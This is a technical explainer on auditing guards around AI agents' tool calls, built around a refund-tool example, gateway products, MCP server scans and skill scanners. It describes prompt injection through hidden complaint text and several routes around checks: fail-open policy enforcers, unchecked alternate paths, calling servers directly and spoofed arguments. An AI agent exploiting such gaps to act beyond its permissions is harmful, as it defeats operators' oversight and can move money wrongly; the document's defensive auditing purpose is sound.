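A prompt instruction such as "Never refund more than the order total" does not meet the definition of a guard. It may make a bad call less likely, but it cannot block one the model has already produced. David C explains that a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It predicts the next token, roughly the next piece of a word, from all the text so far, including a customer's complaint. A database can enforce such a separation, so developers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an attack that passes off data as a database command. For language models, he therefore recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do.

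Prompt instructions are still worth writing, since they cost little and may reduce ordinary mistakes. A reviewer should record them separately from guards.

### A guarded refund

The shop could combine several of these measures:

```python
@tool
def issue_refund(order_id: str, amount: int) -> str:
    order = db.get_order(order_id)
    if order.customer_id != session.customer_id:
        raise PermissionError("order belongs to someone else")
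    if order.return_status != "received":
        raise ValueError("item not returned")
    if not 0 < amount <= order.total:
        raise ValueError("amount out of range")
    if amount > 5_000:                       # 50 dollars
        return queue_for_staff(order_id, amount)
    stripe.Refund.create(charge=order.charge_id, amount=amount,
                         idempotency_key=f"refund-{order_id}")
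    return "Refund sent"
```

| What goes wrong | What stops it | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a refund of a stranger's order | Check that the order is hers | Authentication alone, amount limit |
| Hidden text in a complaint requests a refund for an item the customer kept | Check that the item came back | Authentication, prompt instruction |
| The model writes 1,270,000 cents instead of 12,700 | Amount limit | Idempotency key, retry bound |
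| The connection drops after a partial refund and the program retries | Idempotency key | Retry bound |
| The model repeats a partial refund ten minutes later | Key based on the order | Random key |
| The item came back damaged by the customer, and the model refunds $40 anyway | Nothing in this code | All of the above |

The amount limit is partly redundant. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a shop can refund one charge several times, but the total cannot exceed the original charge, and the money can only go back to the original payment method. Diplomat-agent's sample output flags `stripe.Refund.create()` for having "no amount limit", which is true of the function, but Stripe still caps the total refunded on each payment. The ownership and return checks matter more, because Stripe does not know the shop's returns policy.

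The damaged-item request passes every check because it has a valid order, customer and amount. A lower threshold for staff approval could catch it, but would also produce more prompts.

### Contracts for 496 model calls

Making a table like this one requires knowing what the tool should refuse. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to work this out for 40 popular open-source agents, including Skyvern and OpenClaw, and then compared it with what the code does. They examined 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. These are model calls rather than tool calls. Some choose tools, and others only summarise a conversation. About 48% of the model outputs determine which code runs or are themselves run as code.

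The study borrows the term "contract" from program verification. The notation {P} C {Q} means that if condition P holds before command C runs, condition Q holds afterwards. For ordinary code, a programmer can try to prove Q by studying C. When C is a call to a model, Q holds only if the program checks the reply. In the study, a contract constrains when the program calls the model, what it sends, and which replies it accepts.

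Weng and colleagues assign each constraint one of three levels of assurance. A prompt-only constraint is an instruction that the program never verifies. A code-checked constraint is tested by the program, which rejects or repairs bad values. A capability-bound constraint is one the program has no means to break, for example because the model never receives the necessary tool. In the shop, "do not exceed the order total" could be a sentence in the prompt, an `if` statement, or a tool with no amount argument.

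The authors rank the levels by what can break them. In their ranking, a model error or injected text can break a prompt-only constraint, only a bug in the check can break a code-checked one, and nothing can break a capability-bound one. This is slightly oversimplified, because someone can later give the agent a broader key or another tool. The code-level mechanisms in the study also include approval prompts, such as those in the coding agent Cline, which depend on the attention of the person answering.

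A reader of code can list the checks it contains, but a missing check leaves no trace. Weng and colleagues therefore had separate AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, produce an expected contract and an implemented one:

1. A specification agent read the code and described what the call must achieve. Its description had to remain true if someone replaced the current prompt format, parser and guards.
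2. A derivation agent saw only this description. It listed ways the call could fail and proposed constraints to prevent them.
3. An extraction agent saw only the code and listed the constraints already there.
4. A comparison agent matched the two lists.

The derivation agent could add a constraint to its list only if it could describe a failure that the constraint would prevent. The constraint also had to allow legitimate behaviour and cover something the others did not. For the refund agent, the list might include "the order belongs to the customer" and "an unreadable reply never leads to a payment", whether or not the shop's programmers had thought of them.

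Three of the authors reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgments in total. The result was 2,699 expected constraints and 5,017 implemented ones.

### Present but inadequate

Of the 496 call sites, 82% had code checks both before and after the model call. Yet of the 492 sites with a usable expected contract, only 26 (5.3%) met all of it. Across all sites, 63% of the expected constraints were unmet.

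The 82% is compatible with Guarnelli's finding that 76% of functions with side effects had no guard, because Weng and colleagues counted model calls and accepted a much wider range of checks, including tests of whether a feature is switched on. Many of these checks keep the program running rather than restrict what it does. Among the checks that run after the call, the most common extract or tidy up the usable part of a reply (557) or handle errors and retries (479). Only 114 were allow-lists or range checks.

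In an especially bad case, the coding agent Codewhale runs part of a model's reply as Python if the reply contains a certain code marker. The only check on the reply is whether it contains code. Nobody has to approve the execution, and it doesn't happen in a sandbox, even though the documentation describes the feature as "sandboxed".

| Phase | Implemented constraints | Enforced by code or lack of capability | Expected constraints unmet |
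|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 1,450 | 99% | 62% |
| In the request | 1,617 | 33% | 47% |
| After the reply | 1,950 | at least 97% | 72% |

The phase after the reply has the most checks and the highest share of unmet constraints. Programs often test whether a reply parses, but less often whether it names an action the program offered. In the request, 268 constraints on form appear only as instructions, although code could check them. For example, the prompt for the market analyst in TradingAgents, a financial agent, specifies at most eight indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

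The 5.3% figure sounds worse than the 63% partly because it counts only sites that meet every constraint. A site with four constraints and an independent 37% chance of meeting each would meet all four only 2% of the time, and a 90% chance would raise that only to 66%. The median site met a third of its expected contract, which better describes the typical case.

"Unmet" also covers several situations. The program enforced 39% of all expected constraints for only some values, conditions or paths. Another 15% had no counterpart in the code, 5% conflicted with what the code allowed, and 4% had a check that was too weak or came too late. A scanner that searches for missing guards could find at most the 15%, and would probably count many of the partially enforced constraints as met.

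Higher-stakes call sites, whose output could steer or become running code, were only slightly better protected than others. At these sites, 61% of expected constraints were unmet, compared with 66% elsewhere. Where the expected contract called for a capability limit, only 25% of the constraints had one, while 40% had a code check instead and 8% had only a prompt instruction.

### Fail-open handling

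A guard fails open if it lets the call through when the guard itself breaks, and fails closed if it blocks the call. A few lines are enough to make a refund check fail open:

```python
try:
    verdict = policy_model.check(order_id, amount)
except Exception:
    verdict = "allow"
```

The code now approves the refund whenever the policy service times out. Developers have an understandable reason to write this, since denying refunds on a timeout would stop all refunds during an outage. But an attacker who can make the check crash can get refunds that it would have rejected.

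Weng and colleagues found 146 gaps of this kind, spread over 30 of the 40 systems. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI has an optional policy enforcer that uses a model to check whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model can return "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the code returns "allow". Five of the function's six exit paths let the call proceed. Two later guards would block the call if the enforcer reported an error, but it returns an ordinary approval instead.

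A check can also fail closed in some cases and open in others. STORM, a program that writes Wikipedia-like articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate, and rejects the topic if the reply starts with "No". If the request raises an error, STORM also rejects the topic. But if the model replies "no" in lower case, or refuses to answer, STORM approves the topic.

General software has the same problem. OWASP's 2025 list for web applications adds a category for mishandling exceptional conditions, which includes failing open, as Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025* explains.

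### Checks on one path only

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Weng and colleagues found 101 gaps across 28 systems where a check covered the main path but not another. SWE-agent, a coding agent, is supposed to take one action per reply. It enforces this limit when the model uses function calls, but not when the model replies in the other formats that SWE-agent can parse.

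Suppose the shop adds a second tool, `close_complaint`, which can issue a goodwill refund by calling Stripe directly. The checks in `issue_refund` still work, but an attacker can now avoid them by using the new tool. The developer could fix this by moving the payment and its checks into one shared function that both tools have to use. A scanner that looks for guards only in the tool's own body would then miss the checks, so it could give this design a worse score than the original, even though it is safer.

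### The authors' own norm

The most obvious objection to these results is that Weng and colleagues wrote the standard that the programs failed. No developer had agreed to the expected contracts, and other analysts might have required less.

The paper acknowledges that other analysts might choose slightly different constraints, but says that each constraint had to prevent a specific failure and that two reviewers who could not see the code checked all of them. The reviewers' agreement on the expected contracts was 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance, and 0.60 on the more familiar Cohen's kappa. These scores are compatible because kappa can be low when nearly all items receive the same label, as they did here. But the reviewers were also among the paper's authors and worked from shared guidelines, so their agreement shows that they applied the standard consistently, not that developers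 would accept it.

The paper also considers whether details of the code leaked into the specifications. Reviewers flagged 48 specifications for this, and leaving them out changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. Also, 15% of the constraints have no counterpart in the code, so they could not have been copied from it. These findings answer the concern that the standard was too close to the code, which would make programs look better than they are, but they do little to show that the standard was not too demanding.

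That charge weakens the 5.3% more than the 63%, because removing a single disputed constraint can turn a failing site into a passing one. Even if a quarter of all expected constraints were unnecessary, and all of those were unmet, about half of the rest would still be unmet (1,022 of 2,024). The expected contracts also cover both safety and quality, such as requiring that a summary not be empty. Before their runtime tests, Weng and colleagues screened the gaps and ruled out a security threat for 83% of them. The 63% is therefore better evidence that checks are incomplete than that agents are dangerous.

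### A rubric for coding guards

A reviewer who codes guards by hand can record four things about each one:

| Question | Possible codes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where does enforcement happen? | Prompt only; tool function; caller or helper; framework; gateway or provider; no capability granted | The line or setting that blocks the call |
| What does it cover? | Actions, arguments and routes, each marked full, partial or none | A list of every route to the side effect |
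| How does it fail? | Closed; open; depends on a setting; unknown | Behaviour on errors, timeouts, and empty or unexpected replies |
| Who can switch it off? | Administrator; developer; user; the agent itself; nobody while it runs | Flags, saved permissions, configuration files that the agent can edit |

"Prompt only" lets the reviewer record an instruction without counting it as a guard. Diplomat-agent lets developers mark a function with a `checked:ok` comment and a reason, such as "protected by API gateway". The comment shows a reviewer where to look for a guard, but does not prove that the guard exists.

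Settings can change the answers to the last two questions without changing the agent's code. Arcjet's *Agent guards testing and reference*, documentation for a commercial guard, describes a dry-run mode in which a rule records its result but does not block the call. The customer also chooses what happens if the guard fails. Users can also switch guards off. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

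Reviewers would record the staff approval in the refund tool as enforced in the tool function, and note that developers can switch it off. It covers refunds above $50 made through `issue_refund`, but not those made through `close_complaint`. Its failure behaviour would be listed as "unknown" until someone reads `queue_for_staff`. Reviewers should use "unknown" freely. If a tool sends its requests through a gateway whose rules they have not seen, they should enter "unknown" for what the gateway covers, because "none" would be a guess.

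## Finding guards that sit outside the repository

A reviewer who has written "unknown" beside a gateway can often find the answer outside the agent's code. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by two scientists at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues that checks written into tools become hard to audit when scattered across many services. It recommends a single checkpoint between agents and tools, which AWS sells. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) advertises that security teams can set rules "without modifying agent code". A repository scan would therefore give the same result before and after a team adds such a rule.

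### From web middleware to the payment provider

Some guards are in the repository but outside the function that a scanner examines. For example, a web framework runs code called middleware on each request before the function that handles it. The shop's middleware might reject anyone who has not logged in. A scanner that starts at `issue_refund` and follows the calls it makes won't reach that code, because the middleware ran earlier, on the request that started the conversation. The login check also doesn't stop a logged-in customer from asking for a refund she isn't owed.

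Most of the other guards are further away.

| Layer | What it could do for the refund tool | Where a reviewer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Web middleware | Reject people who have not logged in | Another file in the repository |
| Transport authentication | Require a token before the MCP server accepts a call | Server code or hosting settings |
| MCP or API gateway | Block refunds above a limit | Policy files or the vendor's console |
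| Identity and credential scopes | Give the agent a key that cannot make refunds | Cloud identity settings, Stripe account |
| Database permissions | Let the agent read orders but not change them | Grants in the database |
| Sandbox and network rules | Restrict which addresses the agent can connect to | Container and firewall settings |
| Administrators' settings | Stop employees from turning off permission prompts | Device management or the vendor's console |
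| Payment provider | Refuse to refund more than the original charge | Provider's account and documentation |

Transport authentication matters mainly for remote MCP servers, which need the same protection as any other web service. A local server shares a trust boundary with the AI application that starts it, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*.

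A check in the code can depend on one of these outer layers. The rule that a refund must not exceed the order total works only if the agent can't change the total. A database administrator can ensure this by giving the agent's account read access and nothing else:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO support_agent;
```

If the account could also update orders, the agent could use another tool to raise the order total just before the refund, and the check would pass. A scanner would count the check as a guard whether or not the account had that permission.

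### A refund through two gateways

Suppose the shop moves `issue_refund` to a remote MCP server and puts a gateway in front of it. A support employee asks her AI assistant to refund order 4821, and the assistant's client sends the gateway a call with an amount of 12,700 cents. Two current products, Permit MCP Gateway from the authorisation company Permit.io and AWS's AgentCore Gateway, would each run several checks on the call.

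**Authentication.** According to *Permit MCP Gateway overview*, Permit's gateway verifies the client's access token, which identifies the employee and the agent. It treats each combination of a person and a client as a separate agent. The gateway holds the token for the server behind it and doesn't pass it to the client, so the assistant can't use that token to bypass the gateway. AWS's gateway also receives a token, and its policies can use facts stored in the token, such as a username. The model can't alter these facts.

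**Policy check.** AWS writes its policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. The worked example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* happens to be a refund tool that only one user may use, for up to $500. Reduced to the amount, such a rule looks like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 500 };
```

The gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a single rule that forbids a call overrides any that permit it. A rule can still set the wrong limit. AWS states the requirement as "$500 or less", but the condition rejects a refund of exactly $500. The shop's tool takes cents, so the same condition would cap refunds at just under $5 and block the employee's request. The reverse mistake would be more expensive, because a limit of 50,000 written for cents would allow refunds of almost $50,000 from a tool that takes dollars.

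Permit's gateway gives each tool a trust level of low, medium or high. An agent can call a tool only if the employee using the agent has granted it that level and an administrator has allowed her to do so. *Permit MCP Gateway architecture* explains that when an administrator imports a server, the gateway suggests a level for each tool based on words in its name. It suggests high for names containing "delete", medium for names containing "send", and low, the level for reading, for names without a listed word. `issue_refund` contains none of the listed words, so unless the administrator corrects the suggestion, any agent with permission to read could also issue refunds.

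**Rate limit.** AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes limits per caller, per tool or per target system, so the shop could allow each employee a few refunds a minute. Permit's hosted gateway limits requests per IP address. Permit doesn't publish the exact limits, but it sets them high enough for a corporate network where many people share one address, so they probably wouldn't stop a slow run of wrongful refunds.

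An administrator of Permit's gateway can require human approval for chosen tools. *Require human approval for agent tool calls* describes how the gateway holds the call and shows the approver its exact arguments. If nobody answers within five minutes, the gateway rejects the call. The administrator can also exempt trusted agents. By default, the exemption applies to everyone in the company who connects with a trusted agent's ID, even someone who has copied the ID into another client.

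Approval can mean different things in different products. In TrueFoundry's *MCP Tool Approvals*, one approval lets later calls to the same tool through for a set period, so an employee who approves a $40 refund may also be letting through a $2,000 refund ten minutes later. The July 2026 MCP specification permits these differences because it recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls but doesn't prescribe an approval process (Wang, 2026, *The Human Gate*). AWS's Cedar policies return only "allow" or "deny", so they cannot hold a call until a person approves it.

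**Log.** Permit's gateway records each decision with the agent, person, tool, server, time and reason. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a dry-run mode for its gateway that is like Arcjet's. A team can set this mode for one policy or for the whole policy engine, and if the engine is in LOG_ONLY mode, none of its policies block anything. Either setting is easy to confuse with the policy's status, which is a separate field. AWS's sample listing includes a policy with the status "ACTIVE" and the enforcement mode "LOG_ONLY", so a reviewer who checks only the status would wrongly conclude that the policy blocks actions.

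Permit's gateway blocks a call if its policy service doesn't respond. AWS says its gateway denies all tool calls if the gateway lacks permission to evaluate policies. But AWS's rate limits fail open by default, and AWS warns customers not to rely on them alone for security.

### Calls and errors that a gateway misses

An MCP gateway can only stop calls that pass through it. In the shop's original code, `issue_refund` ran inside the agent's process and contacted Stripe directly, so a gateway would have had no effect on it. The same is true of the shell commands that a coding agent runs on a developer's laptop.

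Companies can cover some of these routes with other products. Permit offers an *HTTP Egress Proxy* for requests that an agent sends directly to web services. Such proxies work only if traffic goes through them. A program finds agentgateway's *Egress proxy* through the `HTTPS_PROXY` environment variable. If the program ignores the variable, it will connect directly unless a firewall blocks it. Google's *Agent Gateway egress from Agent Runtime to VPC network* describes a gateway that checks all outbound requests, but only from agents whose owners have configured them to use it.

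An agent with valid credentials may also bypass the gateway by contacting the MCP server at its own address. Permit's gateway adds a signed header to every request it forwards, so that the server can reject requests without one. The bypass stays open unless the server verifies this header, which takes a few lines of code that a scan of the server's repository could find.

Even a call that reaches the gateway may fall outside its rules. Besides tools, MCP servers can offer "resources", which are data for the application to read. AWS's policies apply only to tools, and its gateway always allows requests for resources, according to AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*. If the shop offered its customer records as a resource, a policy restricting the `get_customer` tool would not protect them. Permit's gateway checks requests for resources but allows them at every trust level.

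Calls with well-formed but wrong arguments are harder to catch. According to its documentation, Permit leaves input validation and business logic to the server behind the gateway. The trust level of `issue_refund` is the same whether the refund is $5 or $5,000, and whether the order belongs to the right customer or the wrong one. Permit offers an optional language model that checks whether a call fits the task, but warns that the model can miss injected calls and refuse legitimate ones.

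Cedar policies can examine a tool's arguments but cannot verify that they are true. AWS gives the example of a rule that forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The rule takes the date from the tool's arguments, which the model writes. If the model supplies a recent date for an old order, whether through error or because of a hidden instruction, the rule allows the refund. To prevent this, the server would have to look up the real date in the shop's database.

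Repeated refunds are also a problem, because Cedar evaluates each request separately. AWS has added "temporal" policies that can take earlier calls in a session into account. But the client supplies the session ID, so if it sent a new ID with each refund, it would presumably appear to start a new session each time.

### False negatives and false alarms

Terms for scanner errors are confusing because people judge a scanner both as a detector of guards and as a detector of risk, so the same mistake has two names.

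| | An adequate guard exists somewhere | No adequate guard exists |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner credits a guard | Correct | False positive for guards, missed risk |
| Scanner credits no guard | False negative for guards, false alarm about risk | Correct |

When a scanner misses a guard at a gateway, the result is a false negative in detecting guards and a false alarm about risk. If a vendor reports a false-negative rate of 30%, the reader needs to know whether the scanner missed 30% of guards, which makes agents look more dangerous than they are, or 30% of unprotected calls, which makes them look safer.

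Whether a guard is adequate depends on the harm. If a gateway rule limits who can issue refunds, a warning that strangers can issue them is a false alarm, but a warning that nothing limits the refund amount would still be correct.

### How much a gateway could change a scan result

Some invented numbers show how much missed guards could matter. Take 100 calls in an agent's code, of which a scanner flags 76, the same share as in Guarnelli's March scan. Suppose that 40 of the 100 calls go through a gateway that stops 90% of bad requests, and that flagged calls are as likely to go through it as the rest. The number of flagged calls still exposed is

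76 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.90) = 48.6

or about 49. This figure counts a call behind the gateway as a tenth of an exposed call, because one bad request in ten gets through.

Some of the 24 calls with a credited guard may also be exposed, since a guard can be present but inadequate. If only a third of those guards work, 16 calls lack a working check in the code. The gateway protects some of these too, which leaves 16 × 0.64, or about 10, exposed. This brings the total exposed to about 59 of the 100 calls.

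The even spread is only an assumption. Developers may leave checks out of a tool precisely because they know that a gateway protects it, in which case most calls behind the gateway would be flagged ones. Or a careful team might add checks in both places, leaving its older tools with neither. The possible range is easy to calculate. If the scanner flags a share *f* of calls, the gateway covers a share *g*, and it stops a share *e* of bad requests, the flagged and exposed share lies between

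*f* − *e* × min(*f*, *g*)  and  *f* − *e* × max(0, *f* + *g* − 1)

In the example, 40 calls are behind the gateway. Only 24 calls overall are not flagged, so between 16 and 40 of the calls behind the gateway are flagged. That leaves between 40 and 62 flagged calls exposed.

| What the reviewer knows about the gateway | Exposed, of the 76 flagged calls | Exposed, of all 100 calls, if a third of credited guards hold |
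|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–76 | 0–92 |
| It covers 40 calls and stops 90% of bad requests | 40–62 | 56–63 |
| The same, with coverage spread evenly | 49 | 59 |

Without information about the gateway, the scan gives only an upper limit on how many flagged calls are exposed. If the reviewer has not checked the credited guards either, anywhere from none to all 100 of the calls could be exposed.

The 40% in this calculation must be a share of the calls written in the code, because that is what the scanner counts. A gateway's log counts requests instead, and a single busy search tool could account for most of them. So 95% of an agent's traffic could go through the gateway even if the gateway covers only a few of the agent's dangerous functions.

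### Testing MCP servers on the open internet

Some researchers have tested running servers instead of reading code. These tests can reveal a missing token check or a gateway that requires a login, even if neither is visible in the agent's repository.

Zhou and colleagues searched for remote MCP servers with two search engines that index internet-connected machines. They sent the protocol's opening message to 28,715 candidates and found 7,973 live servers. Of these, 3,233 (41%) offered their tools without authentication, and 2,312 (29%) required a fixed token or API key. The other 2,428 (30%) used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password.

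Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the unauthenticated servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal, and it let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, went further and called the servers' tools. In four scans during July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 internet-facing servers, then tested 414 of them with harmless versions of common attacks. Of those tested, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth. Padilla also reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers.

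A server without OAuth may still require an API key or another token, so the 91.8% is not a rate of "unauthenticated servers", although Padilla calls it that in one place. Padilla used only one of the four scans to count servers whose tools needed no credential at all, and found 106 of 464, or 23%.

| Study | No OAuth | No authentication at all |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 70% of 7,973 servers | 41% of 7,973 servers |
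| Padilla | 92% of 414 tested servers | 23% of 464 servers in the third scan |

Well-protected servers are also largely missing from the tests. Padilla excluded servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error and servers that rejected every probe. If the shop put its server behind a gateway that requires a token, Padilla would have excluded it from the 414 instead of counting it as protected. A company could also run its servers on a private network, where no internet scan would find them. The 91.8% therefore describes publicly reachable servers that respond to unauthenticated requests, and it can't be used to estimate the rate for companies with gateways.

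Zhou and colleagues faced a similar problem when they examined OAuth more closely. They started with 1,118 servers that advertised automatic registration of new clients, and had 699 left after removing duplicates and servers that turned out to need no authentication. They could not test 316 of these because of strict enterprise access controls, so the sample left out the servers most likely to have strong authentication. After further exclusions, they tested 119 servers and found 325 flaws in the OAuth process, with at least one in every server. Some of these flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account, for example by luring the user to a prepared link.

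The figures also include many short-lived servers. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 (42%) had disappeared three days later. Padilla suggests that many were experiments or temporary copies that developers created during testing. Such servers may not run long enough to cause much harm, but a survey that counts servers gives each one the same weight as a payment service with thousands of users.

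Padilla's most alarming finding is 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands without authentication. Padilla identified them largely from their names and descriptions, such as `bash_execute`, and sent only harmless test commands. Some of these tools may run in a sandbox with nothing worth stealing. The number of affected servers would be more informative, since one server can provide many tools.

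Live tests can also leave it unclear whether a guard exists. Padilla asked one server's `fetch_url` tool to open an internal address where cloud machines obtain their credentials. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for other requests, and Padilla took this as confirmation that the server could reach the address. But Padilla retrieved no content, and a firewall that silently drops messages can also cause a long delay, so the delay alone doesn't show that a network rule was missing. The tool clearly lacked a check on addresses, which its maintainer later added.

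### Permissions in 18,000 configuration files

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 files named `.claude/settings.local.json` from GitHub. Each file lists what a user allows Claude Code, a coding agent, to do in one project without asking first. *Developers' AI agents pose rising software supply risks* (Salmon, 2026) reports that about one in five files permitted unrestricted file deletion, and nearly 20% let the agent save changes to the main code repository automatically. Some 14.5% allowed the agent to run any Python code, and 14.4% allowed it to run any JavaScript code through Node.js.

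A scanner that reads only Python files would miss these permissions, even though they are in the repository. UpGuard describes the result as one in five developers, but it counted files, and one developer can publish many. People who upload such files may also be less careful than those who don't. UpGuard sells software that detects risky configurations.

The files also may not reflect what the agent can do. Suppose a developer's local file permits deletion:

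```json
{"permissions": {"allow": ["Bash(rm:*)"]}}
```

Her company's administrator may have a separate file with this setting:

```json
{"allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true}
```

Claude Code will then ignore the rule in the local file. Anthropic says administrators can enter such settings in a web console, in which case they are not in any repository. Without the administrator's setting, Anthropic says, Claude Code merges the lists of allowed and denied actions from the different files. The deletion rule would then take effect unless another rule blocked it. UpGuard's one in five measures permissions that users asked for, and an unknown share of them would have had no effect.

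### Checking a deployment

To check one deployment, a reviewer should start with the flagged calls and ask the operator which route each one takes: through a gateway, directly to a web service, to a local server or to a shell. This gives the overlap between flagged calls and gateway coverage, so the reviewer no longer has to assume an even spread. The operator should also supply:

- the gateway's current rules, with their enforcement modes and any agents that skip approval
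- the permissions of each credential that the agent can use, including its database account
- administrators' settings for coding agents
- a week of the gateway's decisions, listed by tool

The operator can compare the gateway's log with Stripe's records. If Stripe recorded 1,040 refunds in a week and the gateway allowed 900, the other 140 did not go through the gateway. Employees may have made some of those by hand on Stripe's website, but the operator should be able to account for them. Denied requests in the log are also better evidence of a working guard than a rule that has never blocked anything.

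Much of the remaining evidence is in infrastructure code, the files that describe servers, networks and permissions, which teams often keep in a separate repository. Red Hat's *Advanced authentication and authorization for MCP Gateway* (2025) uses policies for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers. A reviewer should check whether the agent's MCP configuration points to the gateway or directly to the server. For AWS's AgentCore gateway, the reviewer should check whether the `Mode` field is set to ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY. Trend Micro also recommends checking that each AgentCore gateway has a policy engine. If the deployment sets `HTTPS_PROXY`, the reviewer should look for a firewall rule that blocks connections that bypass the proxy.

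Files can be out of date, and a console setting can override them, so the last step is to test the system. This requires the operator's permission and a test account where refunds move no real money.

| Test | Result if the guard works |
|---|---|
| Call the MCP server at its own address | The server rejects the call |
| Connect to Stripe directly from the agent's container | The network blocks the connection |
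| Request refunds just below, at and just above the limit | Only permitted amounts go through |
| Request a valid amount for another customer's order | The gateway or the server rejects it |
| Stop the policy service and request a permitted refund | The gateway rejects it |
| Let an approval request expire | No refund takes place |
| Request many small refunds in quick succession | The rate limit stops them at the stated number |

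The test results can also replace the 90% assumed in the earlier calculation. A gateway that let through 10% of bad requests would have about a 5% chance of stopping 29 independent ones in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A reviewer who sees it stop 29 out of 29 can therefore be fairly confident that it stops at least 90% of requests like those. The tests need to vary the amount, order, user and route, because a fixed rule gives the same answer each time it receives the same request. The reviewer should also date the results, because an administrator can change a gateway's rules within seconds without changing the agent's code.

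## Checking whether scan findings are real

A reviewer who knows which calls go through a gateway still has to find out whether the scanner analyzed the rest of the code correctly and whether the flaws it reported could do harm. There are three ways to check. Running a second scanner takes little more than computer time. Reading a random sample of calls takes a person days. Trying to trigger a flaw takes longest because the tester needs a working copy of the agent and a safe place to run it.

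### Comparing scanners

Several 2026 studies compared scanners on agent skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task matches the skill's description. Its main file, SKILL.md, is mostly ordinary English.

ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the personal assistant OpenClaw, runs several scanners on the skills people upload. VirusTotal passes the files to about seventy antivirus engines. A static analyzer searches for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to check whether a skill's instructions give an agent too much power.

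*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468. Of the flagged skills, 82% had a flag from only one scanner.

Some overlap would occur by chance. SkillSpector flagged 49% of all skills and VirusTotal flagged 8%, so two unrelated scanners with those rates would both flag about 2,550 skills. These two both flagged 3,286. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

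κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. VirusTotal and SkillSpector gave the same verdict on 53.3% of skills, compared with 51.1% expected by chance, so their kappa was 0.045. The highest kappa for any pair was 0.082.

Kappa can't be high when one scanner flags far more skills than the other. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged, their kappa would have been only 0.16. But this limit doesn't explain the low kappa between VirusTotal and the static analyzer, which flagged similar numbers of skills. Their kappa could have reached 0.91 but was 0.054.

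Much of the disagreement comes from the scanners looking for different things. A language model also gives each ClawHub skill a final verdict based on the scan results and other information. Of the 206 skills with a "malicious" verdict, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Among the 25,504 "suspicious" skills, SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. One skill uses a user's existing login session to save her meeting notes to her computer. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the final verdict was "clean" because the skill openly describes what it does. A scanner that looks for broad access would be right to flag this skill, even if an antivirus engine correctly passed it.

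Koc and colleagues did not use human labels to test which scanner was right. People had independently confirmed some of the skills as malicious, but the authors have not released those labels. Four of the six authors work for NVIDIA and the other two for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

### Scanners against human reviewers

In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found similar disagreement in a later snapshot of the same registry. The static analyzer, VirusTotal and a language-model scanner disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 listings that all three covered.

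To build a reference standard, two reviewers with five and seven years of experience each labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed the cases where they differed. They decided that 69 skills deserved a flag. A flag meant that a skill raised a definite concern that a person should look into, which is a broader test than whether the skill is malicious.

| Scanner | Sensitivity: share of real concerns flagged | Specificity: share of acceptable skills passed | Precision: share of flags that were right |
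|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 81% | 67% |
| Static analysis | 22% | 95% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 85% | 51% |

Agreement that a skill was clean wasn't reliable either. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged.

### Malice, danger and plain errors

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, a directory of skills that are mostly stored on GitHub. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

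Holzbauer and colleagues then examined whether the surrounding repository could explain a flag. They took 2,887 pairs of a skill and a repository from a wider collection, in which both Cisco's scanner and a language model had rated the skill risky. In another analysis, a model read parts of each repository and assessed whether the skill fit the project and whether the project looked malicious. Only 15 pairs (0.5%) remained suspicious.

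This is good evidence that few of the flagged skills came from openly malicious projects. It is much weaker evidence that the other 2,872 were safe, because a skill can fit its project and still be dangerous. The refund tool fits in an online shop's repository whether or not anything limits the refund amount. A reviewer who dismissed missing guards whenever the skill fit its project would miss many real flaws.

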